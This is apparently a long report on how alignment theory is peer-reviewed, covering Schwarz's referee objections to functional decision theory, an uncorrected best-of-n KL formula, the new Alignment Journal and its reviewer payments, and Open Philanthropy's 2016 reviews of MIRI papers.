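### The functional decision theory paper

Referee reports on rejected papers usually stay private, but Schwarz published an edited selection of his objections to *Functional Decision Theory* on his blog. A philosophy journal had asked him to referee the paper, a 2017 preprint by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between options. An agent using causal decision theory chooses the act whose effects it expects to be best. An agent using evidential decision theory also considers what the act would indicate about things the act does not cause. An agent using functional decision theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another, which matters when somebody else has predicted the answer.

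One of Schwarz's examples is blackmail. In an illustrative version, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the victim $50. He predicts people's responses correctly 99% of the time and threatens only those he expects to pay. Someone who always pays is threatened 99% of the time and loses 99 cents on average, while someone who always refuses is threatened 1% of the time and loses 50 cents on average. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing. Causal decision theory recommends paying once the threat has arrived, because refusing then costs $50 and paying costs $1.

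Schwarz called the advice to refuse "insane", but he did not count this against publication, since neither side could prove its view from neutral premises. Several of his other objections were about correctness:

- Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives causal decision theory from basic rules about preferences. Schwarz doubted it because the theorem requires an act to be true when the agent supposes it. If the agent instead supposes that its procedure recommends refusing blackmail, the likely result is that no threat arrives and the agent refuses nothing. The theorem also requires the agent's probabilities to stay coherent, which Schwarz argued they would not if it supposed that a mathematical function gave an output it does not give.
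- They claimed that evidential decision theory tells an agent to perform any act that it is already certain to perform. Schwarz could find no good reason to believe this. He also thought they were wrong that causal decision theory requires agents to consider logically impossible situations.
- They claimed that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems. Schwarz replied that this holds only on a definition of fairness tailored to the theory.

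He supported the last objection with a case in which having children would make a man miserable. The man thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So if he follows the theory, he has children and ends up worse off than a follower of causal decision theory.

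Schwarz also objected to the paper's framing. He wrote that it described the theory in incompatible ways, sometimes making it sound like a version of causal decision theory. It did not mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and it treated the rival theories as plainly faulty although their defenders disagree. Rewriting the paper could have fixed these problems without changing the theory.

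One objection was that the theory needs a way to work out what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different output, and the paper did not supply one. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so without a special rule the agent could derive any outcome from any choice. Yudkowsky and Soares had already called this the main open question. A referee can reasonably ask for more, but the gap was not an error, since they had acknowledged it.

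Schwarz recommended that the journal consider another version after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds, and denied that it was rejected because its authors were outside academia.

A commenter on the blog argued that Schwarz's cases were impossible if predictions were perfect, since an agent who would refuse would never be threatened. The commenter added that if predictions were imperfect, the cases that favour functional decision theory would be more common. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He agreed that purely selfish followers of the theory often do better on average, but did not accept average success as the test of a correct decision theory, so the comment clarified the disagreement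 without settling it. On LessWrong, the person who posted *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* declined to comment on Schwarz's blog. He did not answer another well-known LessWrong comment until May 2020, after a visitor pointed it out to him.

In 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy* published a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Ben Levinstein and Soares, which also defends functional decision theory. Neither this acceptance nor the other journal's rejection settled whether the theory is correct. For some time, academics still rarely discussed it in public. A later forum post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gave this as a reason for writing and cited one exception.

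### Errors found after publication

When someone finds an error in a published journal article, the editor can attach a correction (an erratum or corrigendum) or retract the article. The large machine learning conferences generally have no such procedure, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They have no standing editorial board to remove a flawed paper and cannot force the authors to withdraw it. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status for violating its code of ethics, but an honest mistake in a lemma would not violate that code.

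Authors can still correct the arXiv version, but this doesn't change the copy in the conference proceedings. They can also withdraw the paper from arXiv with a comment, which may contain little detail. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) quotes the comment "Due to a flaw in Lemma 9, the paper has been withdrawn". Readers can learn from this where the proof failed, but not whether the main theorem is false or only unproved.

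Schaeffer and colleagues describe an uncorrected error that matters to safety research. It concerns best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring system chooses the best. Researchers use this method to study what happens when a system is optimised too strongly for an imperfect score. They measure how far the selection moves the system from its original behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

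A 2020 OpenAI paper gave log n − (n − 1)/n as the KL divergence from a model's original distribution when the best of n answers is selected. The formula is exact only if the model never writes the same answer twice. Suppose the model has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, and n is 2. The better answer is selected unless both attempts produce the worse one, so its probability rises to 3/4. The divergence is then (3/4) log(3/2) + (1/4) log(1/2), or about 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. If the model always writes the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is 0, but the formula still gives 0.19.

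The formula that the paper presented as an equality was therefore only an upper bound. Researchers published the correction in 2024 and 2025, after other studies had used the formula. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correction changed those studies' results. The effect may be small when a model rarely repeats a long answer, but confirming this would require rechecking the results.

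Another of their examples is a privacy paper that won an award at ICML in 2022. Critics argued that its proof assumed something stronger than the result, so the theorem was meaningless even if every step was valid.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit criticisms of published papers, including their own, for referees to assess. Those whose work was criticised would take part in the review. The proposal also covers papers that present correct results in a misleading way. Its advocates think this is more practical than trying to prevent all errors before publication, because conference reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks and are too few for the number of submissions.

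They also argue that critics need a prominent place to publish. ICLR accepts public comments, but few people see them. *Distill*, a refereed online journal, published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). The critique has received only 2% as many citations as the original, which suggests that many people who used the original never read the critique, though citation counts don't show who was right.

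The evidence does not show how common such errors are. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their cases as illustrations and acknowledge that they relied partly on anecdotes and personal experience because few refereed studies exist. Some of the cases are disputes about novelty or about whether assumptions are realistic. Referees for the new track would also come from the same overworked pool and could misjudge a refutation as easily as the original paper.

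NeurIPS accepted the proposal as a paper in its 2025 position paper track, but no major conference appears to have adopted it. The closest thing at NeurIPS in 2026 is a category for negative results, which must be surprising and change how people approach an important question. A refutation of a famous theorem might qualify, but the tie in the off-switch proof is too minor. An erratum attached to the published paper would suit it better.

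## Review venues built for alignment theory

Conference reviewers often know little about the reasons behind a safety theorem, and forum readers check whatever interests them. Since 2021, a few alignment researchers have tried to combine the systematic review of conferences with forum readers' knowledge of alignment. They first wrote formal reviews of forum posts, then published conference proceedings, and are now starting a journal.

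### The 2021 proposal

In a January 2021 Alignment Forum post, alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed a journal for the field. He thought that work such as *Logical Induction*, a MIRI paper on how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, was hard to place at a conference. Researchers who posted such papers on arXiv or the forum instead could struggle to get deep feedback. Readers also had no central source of refereed alignment research, so most followed particular people and missed other work.

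Shimi wanted editors from each large alignment group, and for each paper at least one reviewer from a different part of the field. The journal would publish the reviews and name the reviewers. He considered anonymity hopeless in such a small field, because by the end of his doctorate he could usually tell which of the few qualified people had reviewed his paper. He trusted alignment researchers to criticise their friends openly, as they already did on the forum.

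Several commenters doubted that peer review would provide the feedback he wanted. One, who had published in physics, could remember only one useful remark from a referee, which pointed out a typo in an equation. The other remarks were about whether the papers deserved publication. Another commenter argued that referees mostly control quality, while the most valuable suggestions, such as combining two ideas to get something new, tend to come from shared documents and forum threads. That may be true of new ideas, but the objection is weaker if the aim is to find errors, since the physics referee did find one.

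Other objections were about prestige. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they had appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another thought that the big conferences were becoming friendlier to safety work, and advised waiting one and a half to three years. A third thought it paradoxical that the journal would have to win academic respect for topics that many researchers had chosen because the topics were important and lacked that respect.

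An older forum post, *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*, lists more reasons against starting a journal, including that preprints are good enough and that readers can generally judge an article's quality by reading it. The second reason is weak for theory, because someone could read the whole off-switch paper, find it clear and original, and still miss the tie.

Commenters also suggested less demanding ways to get reviews. One was to book reviewers for a two-hour call, in which they would read the paper together and clear up one another's confusions. Shimi himself proposed tokens for the Alignment Forum. A member would earn one by reviewing someone else's post and could spend it to have their own post reviewed.

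### Trial reviews of forum posts

Shimi then tried reviewing without a journal. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), he announced that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review a range of posts in depth. They would ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and try to derive guidelines for an official process. The project was unofficial, but members of the LessWrong team supported it. Shimi admitted that he didn't know how to write a good review of a technical forum post.

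John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered five of his own posts. He didn't want harsh review to be the default, because much forum work is exploratory and needs readers who tolerate unfinished ideas. But he wanted authors who were confident in a post to be able to invite people to "really try to shoot it down", and he wanted posts that survived to gain credibility. He was asking reviewers to look for what this report calls modelling errors, such as a framework being wrong or useless, as well as errors in proofs.

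The first review, *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* (2021), shows that a careful group can misread an argument. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion. Daniel Kokotajlo had described five ways in which someone with a trillion times more computing power might build transformative AI using roughly the methods of 2020. He compared this with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 50% chance that a trillion times more would be enough. He argued that anyone who found his scenarios convincing should raise that figure, and would then usually expect transformative AI sooner.

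The reviewers found the scenarios worrying and agreed that these should shift a reader's probabilities. But they concluded that the post depended on an undefended premise that the world could obtain a trillion times more computing power fairly soon. Without that premise, they wrote, the argument might even make readers expect AI later.

Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed this premise. His argument was about redistributing probability. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that at most 12 extra OOMs are needed, including a 20% chance that at most 6 are. If the scenarios persuade the reader to raise the 50% to 80% and to scale the probabilities for smaller numbers of OOMs in proportion, the 20% becomes 32%. That increase matters even if nobody can reach 12 OOMs, because 6 may be achievable.

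Shimi conceded that he had misread Kokotajlo, who had put the bulk of the probability *by* the 12-OOM mark, not *at* it. He still doubted that examples using so much computing power were evidence about 6 OOMs. Another commenter explained the doubt with two coin flips. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads (a 50% chance), 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads (25%), and 3 if both land tails (25%). If you then learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is ruled out and the other two scores are equally likely, because the second coin's result doesn't affect the first. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%. In the same way, evidence that rules out very large amounts of computing power need not make small amounts proportionately more likely.

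Kokotajlo thought this made sense as a general point but did not describe his case. The disagreement had shifted from a premise he never held to a real question about how the evidence bears on smaller amounts. The person who awarded prizes in LessWrong's Review of that year's posts later agreed that the reviewers had not characterised the post fairly. Three people had read it closely as a job, and Kokotajlo still had to correct them. He could do so in the comments, where readers of the review would see the correction. If a journal had rejected the post on the same grounds in a confidential letter, he could not have corrected the reviewers alongside their review.

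Perret's *Review of “Learning Normativity: A Research Agenda”* (2021) went more smoothly. Abram Demski had proposed that AI systems learn norms from feedback that nobody can fully trust, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. His main example was language, which people learn without a perfect standard to copy. Perret objected that language has no single correct usage, since journalists and novelists follow conflicting norms. He also thought that a technical section at the end belonged in a separate post, and that Demski's post hadn't argued that its requirements were critical to safety, though a later post did. These remarks could improve the exposition and expose a weak analogy. The reviewers had no theorem to check, so the trial is little evidence of how well they would have found a false one.

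In a later discussion on the forum, one researcher doubted that a review process would help, because reviewers would need better judgement than the authors. This is a serious problem for arguments about how AI will develop, but less so for proofs, because a reader who could not have invented a theorem can still notice that a phrase like "at least as large" allows a tie.

### The Proceedings of ILIAD

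The organisers of ILIAD, the conference on the mathematics of alignment, made the next attempt. About 120 people attended the first conference, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. Afterwards the organisers refereed papers for a small conference journal and published nine. They write candidly about what went wrong in *Proceedings of ILIAD: Lessons and Progress* (2025).

The organisers randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two other papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The process took more than eight months, and the organisers thought it should take two at most. It was a lot of work for people with other priorities, and they found it hard to apply a consistent standard. The organisers' main worry had been that nobody would submit, but enough people did. They judged the overall quality good and decided to continue.

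Random assignment is a poor way to check theory, though it is fair and quick to arrange. If 3 of 20 submitters could follow a proof, two reviewers drawn at random would include at least one of them only about 28% of the time. The organisers had in effect reproduced a problem found at conferences, where a paper can have enough reviewers but none who can judge it. The field is small enough for an editor to match reviewers to papers by hand.

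They changed the method for the second issue, attached to the ODYSSEY conference in August 2025. They planned to post submissions publicly, accept unsolicited reviews and keep the discussion between authors and reviewers private. They would pay $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether positive or negative. One reviewer of each accepted paper would receive another $100 for writing a **reviewer abstract**, a public summary that includes the paper's caveats. At 2.5 reviews per paper and an average of $300 each, plus the $100, a paper cost about $850.

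Jess Riedel, Dan MacKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, reported the early results. The organisers were very pleased with the abstracts and saw very little of the conflict they had feared between reviewers and authors over the wording. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suspected that payment should depend on the whole exchange with authors, though they couldn't separate the effect of money from that of the conference deadline. They had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers. ODYSSEY shows that researchers will write reviews and public abstracts when offered money, but not that the offer made them check proofs more carefully.

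### How the Alignment Journal handles a paper

The Alignment Journal grew out of these experiments. Riedel, a physicist, and MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, are its managing editors. They and their colleagues described most of the procedure in April 2026 as a tentative plan, and the rules announced later that year confirm several parts of it. A paper goes through these steps:

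1. The author posts it, under their own name, on arXiv or on one of four other preprint servers.
2. A senior editor decides whether it is worth reviewing. The journal declines benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and essays that set out a position or agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.
3. If the paper passes, the journal lists it publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or suggest someone else.
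4. An action editor, who does roughly the job of an area chair at a conference, chooses the reviewers. The editor will typically invite no more than one person suggested by the author.
5. Reviewers and authors discuss the paper in confidence. The reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are. Reviewers can ask a question before writing a report, so that they don't spend pages on a misunderstanding.
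6. If the editors accept the paper, one reviewer writes the reviewer abstract. Authors can ask for changes to it, and if they cannot live with the result they can withdraw the paper.
7. The journal publishes the paper with both abstracts, free to read, and normally names the reviewers.

The journal requires a preprint before it begins peer review, but arXiv now requires proof of peer review before it accepts a computer science position paper. Together, these rules could have shut out some conceptual papers, so the journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not permit and asks the author to explain.

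Public listing should help with the matching problem that spoiled the first ILIAD issue, because it reaches people no editor would have thought of. But if a listed paper never appears in the journal, everyone can infer that the editors rejected it or the author gave up. The founders acknowledge that this might deter some people, particularly those from fields without open review, but most of the feedback they had received on the idea was positive.

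When a paper is rejected, its authors can publish the confidential review conversation if they think it was unfair, with the reviewers still anonymous. Reviewers can also adapt their own comments and post them, for instance as a comment paper on arXiv. Readers of the preprint may then learn why the journal declined it, but if neither side publishes anything, an error the reviewers found can stay in the preprint, as it can after any conference rejection.

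The journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value. Correctness covers arguments as well as proofs, and authors must state caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. This rule directly addresses the overclaim in the off-switch paper's abstract. Insight means the paper improves people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. Value means at least some alignment researchers have no better use of their time now than reading it.

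The editors also invite negative results and say they would like more of them. They list impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Machine learning conferences have no regular place for refutations, and researchers have had little reason to write up failed formalisations. An author who spent six months trying to turn an intuition about shutdown into a theorem, and found that two of the requirements conflict, could save others the same work by publishing the result. Negative results must still pass the value test. A refutation of a widely cited theorem would pass easily, but an equally sound counterexample to a little-known one might not.

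The Alignment Journal's rules for correcting its own papers are more restrictive. It has chosen a permanent version of record, so any correction will have to appear beside the paper. When the organisers planned the second ILIAD issue, they imagined a future journal in which authors could update papers almost instantly after publication, and editors could commission a new review if problems came to light. But because the published version is fixed and the submitted preprint is also public, people studying review can compare the two and see which theorems acquired new assumptions between submission and publication.

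### What a reviewer abstract adds

When a conference accepts a theory paper, readers learn only that some reviewers thought it was good enough. Demski's *Communication & Trust*, one of the ODYSSEY papers, shows that reviewers may know much more than that.

Demski writes about updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory. An agent following it acts on the policy it would have chosen before observing anything, rather than choosing the best action given what it has just observed. Demski asks whether such an agent would ever want to rewrite itself to follow some other theory. He wrote in his abstract that earlier proofs on this question were not entirely satisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and he offered a new attempt based on communication between the agent at different moments.

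Daniel Herrmann, one of the reviewers, wrote the second abstract, which describes the paper's two main theorems. Roughly, the first shows that in certain "fair" decision problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second gives conditions under which that trust is self-fulfilling, and so justified. As in the off-switch theorem, the word "strictly" matters, because the first theorem allows ties and so does not rule out an agent that is indifferent between staying as it is and modifying itself.

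Herrmann then gave several warnings:

- The new theorems also rest on strong assumptions, which readers should examine carefully.
- Copies of the agent must be able to recognise one another and coordinate.
- Demski treats two copies that see different things in the same way as one agent that could have seen either. In one of his problems, a copy that sees red and a copy that sees green count as separate instances. This suits updateless theories better than theories in which an agent updates on what it sees.
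- People looking for surprising mathematics may be disappointed, because the contribution is mainly a clearer concept of fairness.

The third warning is the most useful to a critic. Herrmann warned that Demski's framework partly builds in one side's way of counting agents, which matters to anyone hoping to use it to judge between updateless theories and their rivals and so resolve the stalemate between Schwarz and the defenders of functional decision theory. Demski had been open about this in the paper, so it was neither a mistake nor an overclaim, but someone who cited the result knowing only that the paper had been accepted could easily have misunderstood or overstated it.

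Reviewers were equally frank in other ODYSSEY abstracts. One called the main result of a paper on random neural networks a fairly straightforward, though useful, extension of known results. Another, reviewing a mathematical model of how general abilities emerge in AI systems, said it was unclear how far anybody should believe the model was good. The second reviewer was warning of a possible modelling error, which checking the paper's algebra could not have revealed.

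Herrmann does not say in his abstract whether he or anybody else checked every step of the proofs. The instructions to reviewers called for 150 to 500 words on caveats, strengths, weaknesses and relations to earlier work, but not for a statement of what they had verified. The 2021 NeurIPS review form, by contrast, had a score for having checked the mathematics carefully. A sentence such as "I checked both theorems but not the appendix" would help readers judge the chance of a proof error more than a paragraph about the paper's audience would.

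### Paying for reviews

The journal plans to pay more than ODYSSEY did, most likely $500 to $2,000 a review. Its founders think spending about $3,000 on reviewers for an average paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They published a formula as one possible starting point and expect to change it.

A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices. The editor would double this sum for an excellent review. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week the report was early, measured against a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

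| | Standard review, a week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay for 20 pages | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | – | $500 |
| Early delivery | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Leaving appendices out of the page count makes sense for most papers but could be a problem for theory papers, which often put their proofs there. The base pay for reviewing a paper with 9 pages of text and 40 pages of lemmas would be $280, or $1,080 if the lemmas counted. The founders have mentioned guidelines for an "effective page length" to deal with long appendices, and a theory journal would need them from the start.

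The bonus for speed also conflicts with thoroughness. A reviewer of the 20-page paper who spends an extra week on a suspicious lemma gives up $100, but could gain $500 if the editor rates the review excellent. So the scheme rewards careful checking only if editors can recognise it. They will recognise it when the reviewer finds a mistake, but a reviewer who checks every line and finds nothing wrong may write a two-sentence report that looks lazy.

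The founders also name other risks. Payment might drive out the goodwill on which unpaid reviewing depends, and they cite research on blood donation. Reviewers might dispute an editor's rating or suspect that flattering reviews earn more, and editors might favour their friends. Academics elsewhere might see the arrangement as researchers passing charitable money to one another. Some of the best reviewers can't take the money, including most people at UK AISI and at American national laboratories, and foreign students on certain visas. They could direct it to a charity, though the founders admit that this is a much weaker incentive. The founders expect to change or drop the scheme if its effects are perverse.

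### Prestige, reviewers and speculative philosophy

In 2021 Shimi addressed the fear that a journal would make alignment researchers publish for the sake of publishing. He thought this would not happen as long as nobody tied jobs or funding to publication. The Alignment Journal is unlikely to meet that condition, because its founders want to make the best results visible to funders and outsiders, and want reviewing and publishing there to count towards a career. They acknowledge that a badly run journal could become a bottleneck for people chasing status. Publication has to bring some credit, because otherwise the journal would attract few submissions, but that credit also gives authors a reason to defend an accepted theorem rather than withdraw it.

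The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from many donors, is paying for the journal's first year. A commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money in the hope of lending prestige to research that suited them. One of the founders replied that taking the money was probably not worth the risk of being biased or appearing so. Donations from individual employees seemed more plausible to the founder, who said the journal would consider them.

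Finding independent reviewers may be harder than finding money. The founders hope to recruit from neighbouring disciplines, whose researchers would question assumptions that alignment researchers share. But papers will often need a reviewer from inside the field as well. The obvious editor for the off-switch paper is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who sits on the senior editorial board and studied the game it is based on. He would spot a misuse of the model sooner than almost anyone, but he also has a stake in how people see it. In April, the founders had not yet settled on a policy on conflicts of interest. They have since arranged for advisory board members who agree to act as ombudsmen to hear complaints against editors.

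The plan to name reviewers after acceptance creates another difficulty, because the field is small and a reviewer who signs a frank abstract may meet the paper's author at the next ILIAD. Reviewers who recommend rejection stay anonymous, and the founders concede that one of them could unfairly block a good paper without anyone finding out.

The journal's most pointed exchange with readers was about philosophy. One commenter argued that most of the key questions about aligning advanced AI are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take speculative work that was not yet clear even to its author. A founder answered that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. He added that publishing in areas with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it at the beginning. He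 considered separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections but thought they would be hard to do well. He also accepted that there was "no point in starting a journal" that excluded the work that mattered.

The announced scope includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and it allows arguments without mathematics if they are precise enough to be shown wrong. This rule is sensible because referees cannot assess a claim that keeps shifting. But it also means that the vaguest arguments, which may influence what researchers choose to prove, will stay on the forums with whatever scrutiny they attract there.

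### Where the journal stands

The journal's founders originally hoped to take their first submissions in April 2026. When they announced the editorial board later that year, they were inviting submissions from selected authors and planned to open to everyone in October. As of 7 October 2026, the journal does not appear to have opened to all authors or published a paper.

Its board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions. Besides Hadfield-Menell, the board includes Vanessa Kosoy of CORAL, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who heads research at the alignment organisation Timaeus, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who now works on safety at OpenAI. Together, the editors and advisers can judge much of the field's mathematics, if they have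 time to read it or know whom to ask.

The founders eventually want to publish papers within about a month of submission, but don't expect to manage that at first. They have promised to release figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. Those figures would show whether the journal had avoided the delays of the first ILIAD issue. To show whether its reviewers catch errors, the journal would also have to count the false theorems and unsupported claims found by reviewers and those found later by readers.

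## Reviews commissioned by funders

Funders commission reviews to decide whether to pay for more research like the work under review, while journal editors use them to decide whether to publish a paper. The funder chooses the reviewers, writes the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. It can also fund a group whose papers did not impress its reviewers. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, did so in 2016 after commissioning a review of MIRI's work on agent foundations. It published many of the reports, so outsiders can see what the reviewers checked, what some of them missed and where they contradicted one another.

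### Five results and twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy found MIRI hard to assess because its research often fitted no single academic field. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI would gain by hiring more people. It considered five:

- Paper 1, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", a 2015 conference paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar
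- Paper 2, an unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors"
- Paper 3, "Inductive Coherence", a 2016 preprint by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues
- Paper 4, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a 2016 preprint by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor
- Result 5, on "logical induction", which MIRI had not yet written up

To review the four papers, Open Philanthropy used four of its own technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. Two advisers read each paper. Two outsiders read each of Papers 2, 3 and 4, but only one read Paper 1, because few people had the right background. Open Philanthropy does not explain why there were eight outside reviewers but only seven outside reports. MIRI wanted Result 5 kept confidential, so only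 Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews.

Open Philanthropy published nine of the reports in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016): the five outside reports on Papers 1, 3 and 4, and four of the advisers' six reports on the same papers. No reviews are public for Paper 2, which divided the reviewers, or for Result 5, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

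Outside reviewers were asked on a form whether the paper addressed its questions "in a logically defensible way based on reasonable premises". They were also asked about its novelty, its significance and how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, but not whether they had checked the proofs. The advisers mainly assessed whether the work would make AI safer.

### Paper 1: trusting a successor

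Suppose a program will install an update only if it can prove the update is safe. The updated program will check later updates the same way, so the original program has to rely on proofs its successor will produce. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of any real power cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL, a logic used by proof-checking software, and relied on a series of increasingly strong assumptions that very large sets exist. A version of the program that makes n + 1 of these assumptions can accept what a version with n proves. A program that starts with three assumptions can therefore approve a successor with two, which can approve a successor with one, until none are left. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that generates the necessary proofs.

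The outside reviewer thought this was the first working system of its kind in a general-purpose logic, and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer also noticed, as non-experts might not, that Fallenstein and Kumar had described a proof system inside HOL but apparently had not built a program there that could check proofs, which self-updating software would need. They had not tried an example of such software either. The paper therefore does not prove that safe self-updating works, though these omissions were not errors, since Fallenstein and Kumar proposed further work in that direction.

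The same reviewer had not tested the software and presumed that its authors had. Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical quality. The praise for Paper 1 is therefore better evidence of its originality and difficulty than of an independent check.

Both advisers doubted that future AI systems would reason mainly by proving theorems. One suggested easier solutions, such as allowing only a fixed number of generations of successors or letting an agent improve only certain modules. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI had tried the module approach without success. He thought limiting the generations would treat the symptom without explaining how a system can reason reliably about itself.

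### Paper 3: probabilities for unproved statements

Researchers use the term logical uncertainty for the problem of assigning probabilities to claims that are already settled by definition but that nobody has worked out. For example, a useful probability for the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7 is about 1/10, with the probabilities of the ten possible digits adding up to 1. Traditional Bayesian analysis less usefully gives 0 or 1, because the definition of π already fixes the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues defined a standard for handling logical uncertainty and gave an algorithm that meets the standard as it runs for longer and longer.

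None of the three published reports on this paper identifies a mathematical error. One outside reviewer wrote that the theorems "seem correct" but left the form's question about technical quality blank. The other answered yes to that question without describing any checks.

Their objections were about usefulness. The algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. If stage n took 2^(2^n) steps, stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. A decision-maker who had to stop early might also be unable to tell how close the current probability was to its final value. An adviser added that a system could meet the standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would eventually correct itself. It could be dangerous if it acted before that correction.

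Soares agreed that the paper needed natural examples. He was less troubled by the speed, because existing theories of ideal reasoning cannot be computed at all. He had also written in a blog post about the paper that the axioms of probability force a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 0 or 1. He accepted the adviser's correction that this holds only if the probabilities also respect the logical relations between statements.

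### Paper 4: gaps in a proof

Paper 4 is about learning from results that arrive late. A forecaster predicts the outputs of computations, and the harder ones take longer to finish. If the result of the nth prediction arrives after a delay of 2^n steps, the forecaster sees only about 20 results in the first million steps. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor showed that under such delays no algorithm can always keep up with the best of a set of prediction methods. They then claimed that if one of the methods makes the best possible use of the available observations, their own algorithm will eventually match it.

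One outside reviewer concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established". The main trouble was in Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends:

- The proof tests prediction methods on a sequence of cases whose length depends on chance. The reviewer thought that seeing part of the sequence could reveal something about later results, in which case an average that the proof needs to be zero might not be zero.
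- The proof takes a bound that holds for any fixed number and applies it to a random one. The chance that a fair die shows at least 6 is one in six, but the chance that it shows at least whatever number it shows is 100%.
- The authors asserted, without proof, that certain quantities form a Markov chain, in which each value depends on the past only through the value just before it. The reviewer was not sure that the theorem needed this.

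Similar problems carried over into Lemma 8. The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort.

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote a clarification stating that the quantities in the first objection depended only on earlier observations, as the proof required, and that the chain was a Markov chain. The authors then updated the preprint, less than six months after posting it. If Taylor was right, the first and third problems were gaps in the explanation rather than false steps. Soares did not mention the random number in his reply, although the reviewer had suggested a fix.

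The other outside reviewer complained of "hand-waving" and wanted more rigorous proofs, but did not mention Lemma 7. The reviewer also doubted the paper's argument for abandoning the usual measure of a forecaster's performance, and noticed that one definition did not specify which sequence of predictions to use. The adviser called the technical quality reasonable. In working notes attached to the report, the adviser wondered how Theorem 1 could be true, suggested a possible explanation, and soon stopped taking notes. Only one of the three published reports on the paper identifies the gaps in its central lemma.

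The outside reviewers also disagreed about facts. One knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays, while the other cited a 2013 paper that covers some of them and wrote that MIRI had described that paper incorrectly. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate them, and perhaps a month or two to write a formally correct argument. The lower estimate came from the reviewer who had not identified the gaps in Lemma 7, and it may have been lower for that reason.

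The reviewer who found those gaps may have been wrong on another point. The reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to predictors with good records. Soares answered that this method fails on an example in the paper. In the example, one coin toss decides the result for a whole run of predictions, and the forecaster learns the result only when the run is over. After a long run that came up heads, the standard method gives far more weight to a predictor that always predicts heads, although the next run is just as likely to be tails.

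| | Paper 1: reflection in HOL | Paper 3: inductive coherence | Paper 4: delayed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 1 outside, 2 advisers | 2 outside, 1 adviser | 2 outside, 1 adviser |
| Correctness | No error reported, but the reviewer did not test the software | Theorems "seem correct" | Gaps in Lemmas 7 and 8, a doubtful argument and an ambiguous definition |
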